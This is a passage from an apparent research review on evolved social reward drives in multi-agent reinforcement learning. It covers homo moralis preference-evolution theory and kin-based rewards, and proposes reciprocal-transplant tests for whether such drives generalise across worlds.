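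Sometimes the reward itself includes a memory of past encounters. Mohamed and colleagues' agents meet the same partners in every episode, so each agent was given a running estimate of how much everyone had earned so far. This estimate reduced the value of further gains for an agent that had been ahead. With it, agents in a game called Escape Room shared the burden of holding a door open for the others, which had previously fallen to the same agents each time. If an experimenter moved this reward to a world in which every partner was a stranger, the rule would be the same, but the agents would have no record of their partners' past earnings to apply it to. A failure there could mean that the drive depends on repeated meetings rather than on those particular partners.

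## Models of preference evolution: drives that depend on who meets whom

An agent loses by repeatedly helping defectors, but a drive to help can still spread if agents that have it mostly meet each other. Economists have modeled this by letting evolution select what people want, while people choose how to get it. Alger and Weibull analyze such a model in *Homo Moralis* (2013) for a very wide range of possible preferences.

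Their model has the same two levels as a search for rewards. Each person acts to maximize a utility function, which corresponds to an evolved drive, and selection depends only on the resulting payoffs. But these people optimize perfectly and have correct beliefs about the population, so any advantage of a drive has to come from how people affect each other. The foraging rewards, by contrast, helped by making up for a learner's limits.

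### The chance of meeting one's own kind

People meet in pairs in a large population. Nearly all of them (the residents) have the same preferences, and a small share $\varepsilon$ (the mutants) have different ones. The index of assortativity is

$$\sigma = \lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\big(\Pr[\text{resident partner} \mid \text{resident}] - \Pr[\text{resident partner} \mid \text{mutant}]\big)$$

When mutants are very rare, residents almost always meet residents, so $\sigma$ is the chance that a mutant meets another mutant. It is 0 if pairs form at random, 1/2 for siblings who each copy the preferences of one parent chosen by a coin flip, and 1/4 for half-siblings.

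$\sigma$ can be positive even if nobody recognizes anyone else's preferences. Suppose a new ethics course changes the values of 40 students in a class of 100, and half of all graduates go into business with a classmate. A student with the new values has 39 like-minded classmates out of 99, so $\sigma$ is 0.5 × 39/99, or about 0.2. It is positive because the new values spread within a group whose members also tend to work together. Wang and colleagues used assortative matching, which brings similar agents together more directly.

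### A mix of selfishness and morality

Let $\pi(x,y)$ be the payoff from playing $x$ against a partner who plays $y$. Alger and Weibull give the name *homo moralis* to anyone whose utility is

$$u_\kappa(x,y) = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,y) + \kappa\,\pi(x,x)$$

The first term is the person's actual payoff. The second is the payoff they would get if their partner did the same. The degree of morality, $\kappa$, runs from 0 for a selfish person to 1 for a "Kantian", who does whatever would be best if everyone did it.

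The main theorem is that *homo moralis* with $\kappa = \sigma$ is evolutionarily stable, meaning that residents with these preferences earn more than any sufficiently rare mutants who behave differently. The theorem holds if people cannot observe each other's preferences, everyone plays a best response to the population they face, and the residents have only one best response to their own behavior.

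The proof rests on a simple observation. A rare mutant who plays $y$ among residents who play $x$ earns, on average,

$$(1-\sigma)\,\pi(y,x) + \sigma\,\pi(y,y)$$

which is exactly $u_\sigma(y,x)$. The residents have already chosen the behavior that maximizes this expression, so the best a mutant can do is copy them. The theorem has a second part, on residents whose preferences lead to a single behavior that differs from this one. Some mutant can always invade such a population, provided that a mutation exists for every possible strategy.

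Selection still cannot favor one preference over another if both lead to the same behavior. In one prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 5 each and mutual defection 3 each, while a lone defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets 2. People with any $\kappa$ up to 1/4 always defect in this game. If $\sigma$ is 0.2, selfish people therefore do exactly as well as people with $\kappa = 0.2$.

### A worked example

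Suppose that two people each decide how much to contribute to something they share, with payoffs

$$\pi(x,y) = x + y - \tfrac{1}{2}x^2$$

Each unit contributed adds 1 to both partners' payoffs, and contributing $x$ units subtracts $x^2/2$ from the contributor's payoff alone. The utility of *homo moralis* is then $(1+\kappa)x + (1-\kappa)y - x^2/2$, which is highest at $x = 1+\kappa$ whatever the partner does. A selfish person ($\kappa = 0$) contributes 1, a person with $\kappa = 0.5$ contributes 1.5, and a Kantian ($\kappa = 1$) contributes 2.

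The table shows what happens when a few newcomers with a different $\kappa$ enter the population.

| Residents | Newcomers | $\sigma$ | Residents earn | Newcomers earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\kappa = 0.5$ | Selfish | 0.5 | 1.875 | 1.75 |
| $\kappa = 0.5$ | Kantian | 0.5 | 1.875 | 1.75 |
| Selfish | $\kappa = 0.5$ | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.625 |
| $\kappa = 0.5$ | Selfish | 0 | 1.875 | 2.0 |
| Selfish | $\kappa = 0.5$ | 0 | 1.5 | 1.375 |

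In the first row, two residents each earn 1.5 + 1.5 − 1.125 = 1.875. A selfish newcomer meets another selfish person half the time and earns 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. The newcomer meets a resident the other half and earns 1 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 2, so the average is 1.75. If pairs form at random, the newcomer almost always meets residents and earns 2.

In general, the newcomers' advantage in this game is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\kappa_{\text{resident}}-\sigma)^2 - (\kappa_{\text{newcomer}}-\sigma)^2\big]$$

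so whichever group has a $\kappa$ closer to $\sigma$ does better. A drive with $\kappa = 0.5$ beats selfishness as long as $\sigma$ is above 0.25. It can therefore survive some change in who meets whom, though at $\sigma = 0.3$ a drive with $\kappa = 0.3$ would displace it.

### General in effect and general in fitness

People with $\kappa = 0.5$ contribute 1.5 in every row of the table. If an experimenter moved this drive from a world of siblings to a world of random strangers, new learners would become just as helpful as before, but selection would remove the drive.

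A drive can therefore be general in two senses. It is general in effect if it produces the same kind of behavior in new settings. It is general in fitness if agents with it also continue to do better there than agents without it. A transplant that only checks whether the new learners still help each other tests generality in effect but not in fitness.

Scoring the whole group does not settle the question either, because selection among individuals can eliminate a drive that raises the group's score. With random pairs, each person earns 1.875 if everyone has $\kappa = 0.5$ and 1.5 if everyone is selfish. But in a mixed population, selfish people earn 0.125 more than the others whatever the proportions, so they would take over and everyone would end up with 1.5. Melting Pot's agents do not reproduce, so its scores do not settle the question either.

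A drive can also maintain fitness in a new population without producing the same behavior there. Alger and Weibull consider people who can see which group a partner belongs to, but not the partner's preferences. In the business-school example, the stable degree of morality is then 39/99, or about 0.39, toward classmates and 0 toward everyone else. Someone with this conditional drive who moved to a population of outsiders only would become selfish, with no loss of fitness. The drive would fail a test that measured helpful behavior. Alger and Weibull similarly expect the same person to show a high degree of morality in the family and a low one in an anonymous market.

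The stable $\kappa$ depends on $\sigma$ but not on the payoffs, so the theory predicts that a change of game is less likely to destabilize a drive than a change of partners. In the hawk-dove game, two animals contest a resource, and the harm from fighting outweighs the resource's value. *Homo moralis* fights $(1-\kappa)/(1+\kappa)$ times as often as a selfish player, or a third as often when $\kappa = 0.5$. A drive that raised contributions in another game would reduce fighting in this one, and it would be stable in both if $\sigma$ stayed at 0.5.

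However, this prediction applies to people who know the payoffs of any game they play and can work out what would happen if their partner acted the same way. The reward networks evolved in Cleanup and Harvest respond to apples and fines, so they could fail in a new game simply because apples and fines no longer reflect what matters in it.

The model also keeps assortativity, $\sigma$, fixed while preferences evolve. Newton (2014), in *The preferences of Homo Moralis are unstable under evolving assortativity*, shows that the main result no longer holds if assortativity evolves too. Behavior is then unstable if it is inefficient, meaning that some people could do better without anyone doing worse.

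### Morality and altruism

Most of the social rewards in the earlier experiments are closer to altruism than to this kind of morality. An altruist's utility is $\pi(x,y) + \alpha\,\pi(y,x)$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on the partner's payoff. In the contribution game, an altruist contributes $1+\alpha$, so $\alpha = 0.5$ gives the same behavior and the same results in the table as $\kappa = 0.5$.

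The two can lead to very different behavior elsewhere. Alger and Weibull give an example, suggested by Ariel Rubinstein, in which two people earn nothing if they choose the same action. If they choose differently, the one who picks the first action gets 2 and the other gets 1. Kantians choose at random, since that is the best rule for everyone to follow if they can't coordinate. If a Kantian visits a country where everybody always picks the first action, the visitor earns 0.5 on average and the local partner earns 1. A selfish or altruistic visitor would always pick the second action, earning 1 and leaving the local with 2, so with these partners the moral drive is worse for both sides than selfishness.

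In *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023) argue that Alger and Weibull's theorem does not favor morality over altruism, though it seems to. They point out that the definition of stability compares payoffs in every equilibrium, so *homo moralis* automatically counts as stable when no equilibrium exists. In their example, two people contribute to a public good, and one person's contribution can partly replace the other's. In some versions of this game, altruists have no equilibrium unless they can randomize. When they could randomize, altruists mixed high and low contributions while *homo moralis* always contributed the same amount, and the altruists earned more whatever their share of the population.

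Another way to add randomizing is to have *homo moralis* ask what would happen if both people independently followed the same random rule. *Homo moralis* then resists invasion, but any equilibrium among such people is also an equilibrium among altruists. Evolution therefore gives less reason to expect a specifically moral drive than the theorem suggests. This objection doesn't affect the contribution game, where an equilibrium always exists, the two drives behave identically, and the advantage of either one depends on $\sigma$ in the same way.

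### When partners can see the drive

The outcome changes if people can observe each other's preferences. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, studied random pairs with hidden preferences and with visible ones. If preferences are hidden, an outcome is stable only if nobody could raise their own payoff by acting differently. In the contribution game, that means both people contribute 1. If preferences are visible, a stable outcome has to be efficient, which here would mean that both contribute 2 and earn 2 each.

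For example, some people might have a drive to contribute 2 to anyone who shares it and 1 to anyone else. They earn 1.5 with selfish partners, just as selfish people do, but 2 with each other. So they never do worse than selfish people, and they do better whenever two of them meet, even if $\sigma$ is 0.

Being visible helps a drive only if it changes what somebody does, so it would not save the drive with $\kappa = 0.5$. People with that drive contribute 1.5 to everyone, and selfish partners contribute 1 whether or not they can see the drive.

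Alger and Lehmann (2023), in *Evolution of semi-Kantian preferences in two-player assortative interactions*, reach a similar result for preferences that can depend on the partner's type. The preference that resists invasion is Kantian toward its own type. Toward other types, it has the degree of morality that would be stable among unrelated people who can see each other's preferences. That degree should be 0 in the contribution game, because a partner's contribution does not respond to one's own.

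Where partners do respond to a drive, being seen to have it can itself be an advantage. Alger and Weibull mention competing firms whose managers know each other's contracts. A firm can earn more profit by rewarding its manager for sales as well as profit, presumably because its rivals expect it to produce more and so produce less themselves. They would have no reason to cut production if they could not see the contract.

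A drive that relies on recognition is vulnerable to impostors. Someone who appeared to have the drive but contributed only 1 would earn 1 + 2 − 0.5 = 2.5 from each person they fooled. A transplant to new partners could therefore fail because the partners cannot detect the drive, or because they can fake it. In the multiplayer learning experiments, preferences are probably partly visible. Agents in Cleanup never see each other's reward functions, but an agent with memory could learn a lot about a partner's drive over 1,000 steps.

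### Learners that value their relatives

In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025), relatedness is an input to the reward itself. Each agent has a genotype, a short list of genes, and receives

$$r_i^* = r_i + \sum_{j\neq i} h(g_i,g_j)\,r_j$$

where $h$ is the fraction of genes that agents $i$ and $j$ share. The agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs $c$ and gives the partner $b$. Cooperating therefore changes an agent's reward by $hb - c$, which is positive when $c/b < h$. This is the same condition as Hamilton's rule in biology, which says that helping can spread when the benefit times the relatedness exceeds the cost.

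The first experiment had 64 agents, one for every combination of six genes with two variants each. They learned by Q-learning and could tell their opponents apart, but could not see their opponents' genotypes. They learned to cooperate with opponents whose similarity to them was above the predicted threshold and to defect against the rest. Without the added reward, they always defected.

In the second experiment, agents could not tell opponents apart, so each had to treat everyone alike. They lived in eight communities of eight, and all members of a community had the same three genes. Agents cooperated more when fewer of their links led outside the community, because they then shared more genes with their average neighbor. If a link to a given outsider is a tenth as likely as a link to a given insider, agents share about 75% of their genes with an average neighbor, so cooperation should be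 worthwhile once $b$ exceeds about 1.3 times $c$. If both kinds of link are equally likely, the average similarity is 49% and $b$ has to be about twice $c$.

Rosseau and colleagues set this reward by hand, and their agents did not reproduce. The match with Hamilton's rule therefore shows that the agents learned what the reward favored, but it does not show that selection would favor the reward itself. The reward could well be general in effect, since it takes relatedness as an input and would adjust to new partners wherever their genotypes are available.

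Whether it would be general in fitness is more doubtful, because $h$ is not the same as $\sigma$. Two random agents from the 64 share half their genes on average, so an agent with this reward cooperates with a typical stranger whenever $b > 2c$. But $\sigma$ compares a mutant's chance of meeting residents with a resident's chance, so it is 0 for random pairs, however many genes the agents share. The others would still help a selfish mutant with the same genotype, because they respond to its genes, and the mutant would save the cost of helping them.

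## How to run and score a transplant test of a social drive

No published study seems to have evolved a social drive, frozen it, and trained new learners with it in a different social world. Moving one drive to one new world would show little, because a poor result might only mean that the new world is harder. A better test would evolve drives separately in several worlds and then try every drive in every world.

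### Every drive in every world

Ecologists face the same problem when they ask whether a population of plants or animals has adapted to the place where it lives. They often answer it with a reciprocal transplant, in which they raise members of each population both at home and in the other populations' habitats. Kawecki and Ebert (2004), in *Conceptual issues in local adaptation*, review how to design and read such experiments. In the version for drives, each evolved drive takes the place of a population and each world takes the place of a habitat. Let $W_{ij}$ be the average score of new learners that have the drive from world $i$ and train in world $j$. With $P$ worlds and one drive from each, the home advantage is the mean home score minus the mean away score:

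$$H = \frac{1}{P}\sum_i W_{ii} - \frac{1}{P(P-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} W_{ij}$$

Here are two invented results, each with two drives and two worlds:

| Drive | Result 1, world A | Result 1, world B | Result 2, world A | Result 2, world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved in A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Evolved in B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

In result 1, the home scores average 0.85 and the away scores average 0.25. The home advantage is 0.6, so these drives work mainly where they evolved. In result 2, the averages are 0.80 and 0.75, so the home advantage is only 0.05.

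In result 2, the drive from B scores higher in world A than in its home world because A is easier for both drives, not because the drive suits A better. For this reason, Kawecki and Ebert prefer to compare populations within one habitat. By that comparison, the local drive scores 0.05 higher than the transplanted one in both worlds. But this comparison can mislead too, since a drive from an unusually successful search might score higher in every world.

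Blanquart, Kaltz and colleagues (2013), in *A practical guide to measuring local adaptation*, show that averaging over the whole table deals with both problems. They model each score as

$$W_{ij} = c + \gamma_i + \psi_j + \alpha\,\delta_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the overall quality of drive $i$, $\psi_j$ is how easy world $j$ is, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything else. The term $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 at home and 0 away, so $\alpha$ is the true home advantage. Every drive and every world counts equally in the home average and the away average, so $\gamma$ and $\psi$ cancel.

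Home advantage can be low even when all the drives perform poorly. It would be zero if all four scores were 0.05, so the table needs a row for the task-only baseline. A low home advantage could also come from an accidental feature that all the worlds share, so at least one world should be different in kind and have no drive of its own.

### Repeating the search as well as the training

Two worlds are too few for a statistical test. With $P$ worlds, the model of Blanquart and colleagues leaves $P^2 - 2P$ independent comparisons for estimating the noise, which is 0 for two worlds, 3 for three and 8 for four. With two worlds, training a hundred learners in each cell would measure the four scores very precisely, but the test would still include only two drives.

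The experimenter should also run the search several times in each world. Kawecki and Ebert similarly recommend sampling several populations from each type of habitat, because two populations can differ through chance events in their history. Repeated searches would show, for example, whether the reward weights in Cleanup and Harvest differ because of the games or only by chance.

The searches would take most of the training runs. Suppose an experimenter evolves three drives in each of four worlds, then tests all twelve drives in every world with ten new groups of learners. The tests would take 12 × 4 × 10 = 480 runs. Each of the two MiniGrid searches took 720 runs, so twelve searches of that size would take 8,640. Once the drives exist, extra controls would add relatively few runs.

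The home scores must also come from new learners. Ecologists often raise all their plants in common conditions for a generation or more before the test, because a plant may do well partly because its mother grew in good soil. In a simulation, new learners and unused random seeds serve the same purpose.

### A score that works across worlds

Returns in one game may run to hundreds of points and in another to less than one. A home advantage calculated from raw returns would then mostly reflect the game with the larger numbers. One way to put them on a common scale is

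$$N = \frac{\text{transplant} - \text{task-only}}{\text{reference reward} - \text{task-only}}$$

where each term is the average score of learners in the same world. A normalized score of 0 means that the drive adds nothing, 1 means that it does as well as the reference, and a negative score means that it does harm.

The hand-designed satiation reward is the reference for the held-out MiniGrid task from *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*. Relative to it, the CMA-ES drive scores (0.457 − 0.004)/(0.768 − 0.004), or about 0.59, and the random-search drive scores about 0.38. The novelty bonus, a useful comparison though not a transplant, scores about 0.08.

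However, the satiation reward is a poor reference, because its designer had specified which events mattered on that task. On UnlockPickup, where the reward lacked this information, the same formula would give the CMA-ES drive a score of (0.349 − 0.003)/(0.073 − 0.003), or about 4.9. That score is high mainly because the satiation reward did so badly.

A reward found by a new search in the target world would be a better reference. If that search uses the same form of reward, the same inputs and the same budget, it estimates how much a drive of this kind can achieve there. The normalized score then measures how much of that benefit the transplanted drive keeps. In a reciprocal design, these references already exist because every world has its own evolved drives.

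The normalized score also takes into account how well task-only learners do, which the home advantage leaves out. If task-only learners in result 2 score 0.10 in both worlds, the transplanted drives keep 92% and 93% of the local drives' benefit. If task-only learners score 0.65, the transplanted drives keep only 50% and 75%, although the home advantage is still 0.05.

The score becomes unreliable when the reference barely beats the baseline, because a small error in either changes the ratio a lot. Experimenters should set a minimum gap in advance, but they shouldn't exclude a world just because simple baselines fail there. The MiniGrid study rejected one possible held-out task because its best baseline scored only 0.008. But the best baseline on UnlockPickup, a training task, scored only 0.006, and the CMA-ES drive raised the score to 0.349.

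A group's average score cannot show whether a social drive is general in fitness as well as in effect. To test that, the experimenter should also train mixed groups, in which only some learners have the drive, and compare those learners with the rest.

### Giving the drive its inputs

When a drive's inputs have no exact counterpart in a new world, the person translating them can build the solution into the translation. Suppose a drive evolved in Cleanup rewards a learner when other players eat apples, and an experimenter wants to try it in a game about putting out fires. If the experimenter counts "another player's house is no longer burning" as eating an apple, the translation already specifies the goal of the new game, so almost any drive that gives a positive reward for this signal will succeed.

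*Autonomous Shaping* (Konidaris and Barto, 2006) offers a partial solution. Its agents learn to predict reward over a series of tasks, and use the predictions to get started on a new task. In the technical report behind that paper, Konidaris and Barto (2005) distinguish two descriptions of a situation. Problem-space is what identifies a state in one task, such as a position on a map. Agent-space consists of sensations that mean the same thing in every task. In their example, a robot has to find a heat source in one building after another. The maps have nothing in common, but the robot can learn that a rising temperature means it is getting closer.

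The experimenters tested this with a rod that had to touch a target in a room full of obstacles. Five beacons gave off signals, and one of them always sat on the target. In small training rooms, the agents learned which signal predicted reward. The experimenters then froze this predictor, cleared everything else the agents had learned, and put them in a much larger room. Agents without a predictor took more than 100,000 steps to first reach the target, while agents with a predictor trained in six rooms took 20,000 to 40,000.

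Konidaris, Scheidwasser and Barto (2012), in *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Shared Features*, later tested what happens when a signal changes its meaning. They placed a single beacon on the target during training, then moved it part or all of the way to a random point in the test room. The predictor still helped when the beacon was moved less than halfway. When the beacon's position was completely random, agents could take nearly four times as long to find the target the first time. That harm was mostly temporary, because the predictions were only starting estimates, which the agents corrected as they learned. A drive, however, keeps giving rewards throughout a learner's life, so a bad choice of inputs could do lasting damage.

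Konidaris and colleagues define a sensor as one function that applies to all the tasks, and they rule out functions that just identify the task and return something different for each. The satiation reward came close to breaking this rule, because picking up a ball counted as "grasping" in one MiniGrid task but not in another.

For a social drive, agent-centered inputs could include how near another agent is, whether it has just moved toward the learner, or a visible sign that it has gained something. The experimenter should choose these inputs before the search begins and calculate them the same way in every world. If a world needs a new translation, someone who hasn't seen the drive's weights should write it. Ideally, a second person should write another, to show how much the result depends on the translation.

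Two other controls use the same inputs. Learners with random drives would show how much of the benefit comes from the translation alone. Task-only learners that observe the signals but get no reward for them would show how much comes from the information in the signals.

### Testing whether the drive is about other agents

A drive that works in many worlds might still have little to do with other agents. The controls proposed below would help to find out. Nobody seems to have run them on an evolved drive, though Fernando and colleagues used an unresponsive "shadow" in a similar way for hand-designed rewards.

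The experimenter could **shuffle the other players' incomes** before feeding them to the drive. If this makes no difference, the drive does not depend on who earned what. A more drastic test would replace them with incomes from a different group's game, which look realistic but which the learner cannot affect. In Cleanup, cleaning the river would then no longer raise the learner's intrinsic reward.

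A tester could **replace the partners** with recordings of their movements from an earlier game, which would look like the partners but never react to the learner. A recording can stop making sense when the learner changes the world, for example by eating an apple that the recorded partner is about to eat. The tester could instead use an object that follows the recorded path and eats any apple it finds. The learner can still affect how much the object eats, but the object cannot return a favor or fire back.

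**The partners stay the same and the environment changes.** The map, the resource and the way players produce it would all be different, but the partners would follow the same rule for treating others, such as cleaning only while somebody else cleans. The partners may have to be programs written for the test, because a trained policy might not work in the new environment at all.

Different social rewards should give different results. A learner with the reward that evolved in Cleanup would probably clean the river for apple-eating objects too, if their apples counted as income. That would count strongly against a claim that the drive is a concern for other agents, though it might not matter to somebody who only wants groups to cooperate. The influence reward of Jaques and colleagues should be zero with either recordings or objects, as long as the learner correctly predicts that its actions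 don't affect theirs.

Every control needs its own task-only baseline, because replacing the partners or the scenery also changes how hard the game is. In the table below, "helps" means that learners with the drive beat that baseline.

| Result | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Helps in new scenery and with new partners, but not with recordings or another game's signals | The drive depends on how other agents respond | All the partners share some accident, such as their learning algorithm |
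| Helps in new scenery, with new partners and with recordings | The drive is useful in many worlds but does not need responsive partners | It works as information or as a push to explore |
| Helps with another game's signals | What these particular partners do does not matter | Both games have the same rhythm, so the signals still carry some information |
| Helps in new scenery, but only with the old partners | The drive relies on how those partners behave | No drive of this kind could help with the new partners |
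| Helps with new partners, but only in the old scenery | The drive relies on the old map or resource | The inputs have changed their meaning |
| Helps new learners only in its original world | The reward is specific to that world | The other worlds had unsuitable inputs or too little training time |
| Does not help new learners even in its original world | The original success depended on inherited policies, a changing reward or luck | New learners need more training |

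Further tests can rule out many of these alternatives. If a drive fails with new partners, the experimenter should check whether a reward evolved among those partners does any better. If it does not, the failure is not evidence against the drive. If a drive seems to depend on how partners respond, the experimenter can next try partners that learn differently or have a different drive.

If all five players have the drive, a higher score may come from the learner, from its partners, or from habits they developed together. Luo and Li similarly warn that a learning rule can seem to progress quickly among agents that train together while getting worse at the skills that carry over to unfamiliar partners. The experimenter should therefore also run one test in which only the learner has the drive and another in which only its partners do.

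### Similar tables that move policies

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses a home-and-away table to compare pairs of agents that trained together with mixed pairs, formed by swapping partners between separate training runs. In one game, the original pairs scored 30.44 on average and the mixed pairs 20.03, a loss of (30.44 − 20.03)/30.44, or 34%. In harder versions of the game, the loss reached 71.7%. Two other games showed no such problem, presumably because they did not require coordination.

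In a transplant test, it would also be useful to measure how much learners' scores drop when they move from their own groups to mixed ones. If learners with the same frozen drive do well in their own groups but badly in mixed ones, the groups have probably developed incompatible habits. The drop can't be expressed as a fraction of the home score in every game, though. In Cleanup, a group without a social reward may earn nothing, so the calculation would divide by zero.

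Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, built a system whose table looks even more like a reciprocal transplant. A language model writes reward functions as code, and a new policy trains on each one. The system then scores every policy under every reward:

$$F[i,j] = \text{Eval}(\pi_i, R_j)$$

The result is called a cross-fitness matrix. Its diagonal shows how well each policy does on its own reward, and the other cells show how well it does on rewards it did not train on. A reward survives only if the policy trained on it earns more of it than a random policy and every other policy in the population.

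The search changes only the reward used for scoring and keeps the physical rules fixed. It never moves a reward to a new world or trains a new learner on a moved reward. If one reward favors running forward and another running backward, their policies will do badly on each other's reward, but this doesn't show whether either reward could teach a different robot to run. The search also has no outside measure of success, since the environments' own task rewards aren't used in training.

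Bolouri and colleagues tested whether the results were useful for new tasks, but they reused the policies. For ten card-game tasks set before the search, they trained a controller to choose among 15 frozen policies. After 10,000 episodes, the controller beat a policy trained from scratch for 20,000 episodes in about 62% of comparisons. A transplant test would instead have used the 15 rewards to train new policies.

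Their way of putting scores on a common scale also wouldn't suit a small transplant test. They set the lowest score in each column to 0 and the highest to 1. Doing this to the two invented results above would give both a home advantage of exactly 1 and erase the difference between 0.6 and 0.05.

### Finding enough social worlds

A full test needs several social worlds in which to run the searches and others to hold out. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides a large supply. Its two games, OpenCleanup and OpenHarvest, are versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest with varied maps and hidden rules. In OpenCleanup, an agent picks up two tools, and only seven of the 16 possible ordered pairs affect the waste. Each of the seven has a different effect, so there are 16!/9! = 57,657,600 ways to assign the effects to pairs. In OpenHarvest, apples come in five colors and three stages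 of ripeness. For each color, the game separately shuffles how much each stage is worth and how quickly an apple eaten at that stage grows back, which gives $(3!)^{10}$ = 60,466,176 sets of rules.

For this purpose, the worlds are less varied than they sound from these numbers. A new learner with a random policy does not know what any pair of tools does, so changing which pair cleans red waste makes little difference to it. The same was true of reversing the controls in Random ABC. There is no reason to expect a drive that depends only on players' incomes to work with one assignment and fail with another. OpenHarvest's worlds vary more in ways that matter socially. In some of them, the most valuable apples are also the slowest to grow back, so selfish eating does more damage. Moving a drive from OpenCleanup to OpenHarvest would be an even larger change, because a learner would have to hold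 back from eating instead of doing unrewarded work.

Training would be difficult because dark waste has to go through two lighter shades before it turns to water, and each step needs the right tools. Learners that start at random might almost never clean anything, with or without a drive. Only language models have been tested on the benchmark so far, and they kept notes over five attempts at the same world. Guo, Fang and colleagues say that training agents to adapt to the hidden rules remains an open challenge. A practical first version could keep the varied maps but use a single cleaning tool, and add the hidden rules only after learners trained on the task reward alone, or on a freshly searched reward, make some progress.

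The benchmark does show why a test should score individuals as well as groups. In one experiment, five different language models played together. In OpenCleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while two others almost stopped. The mixed group collected more apples than any group of identical models except the all-Claude group. But Claude Opus 5.5 earned far less than it had in the all-Claude group, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. In OpenHarvest, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped leaving apples to regrow once the others kept taking them, and the mixed group used up the apples far earlier than the all-Claude group had.
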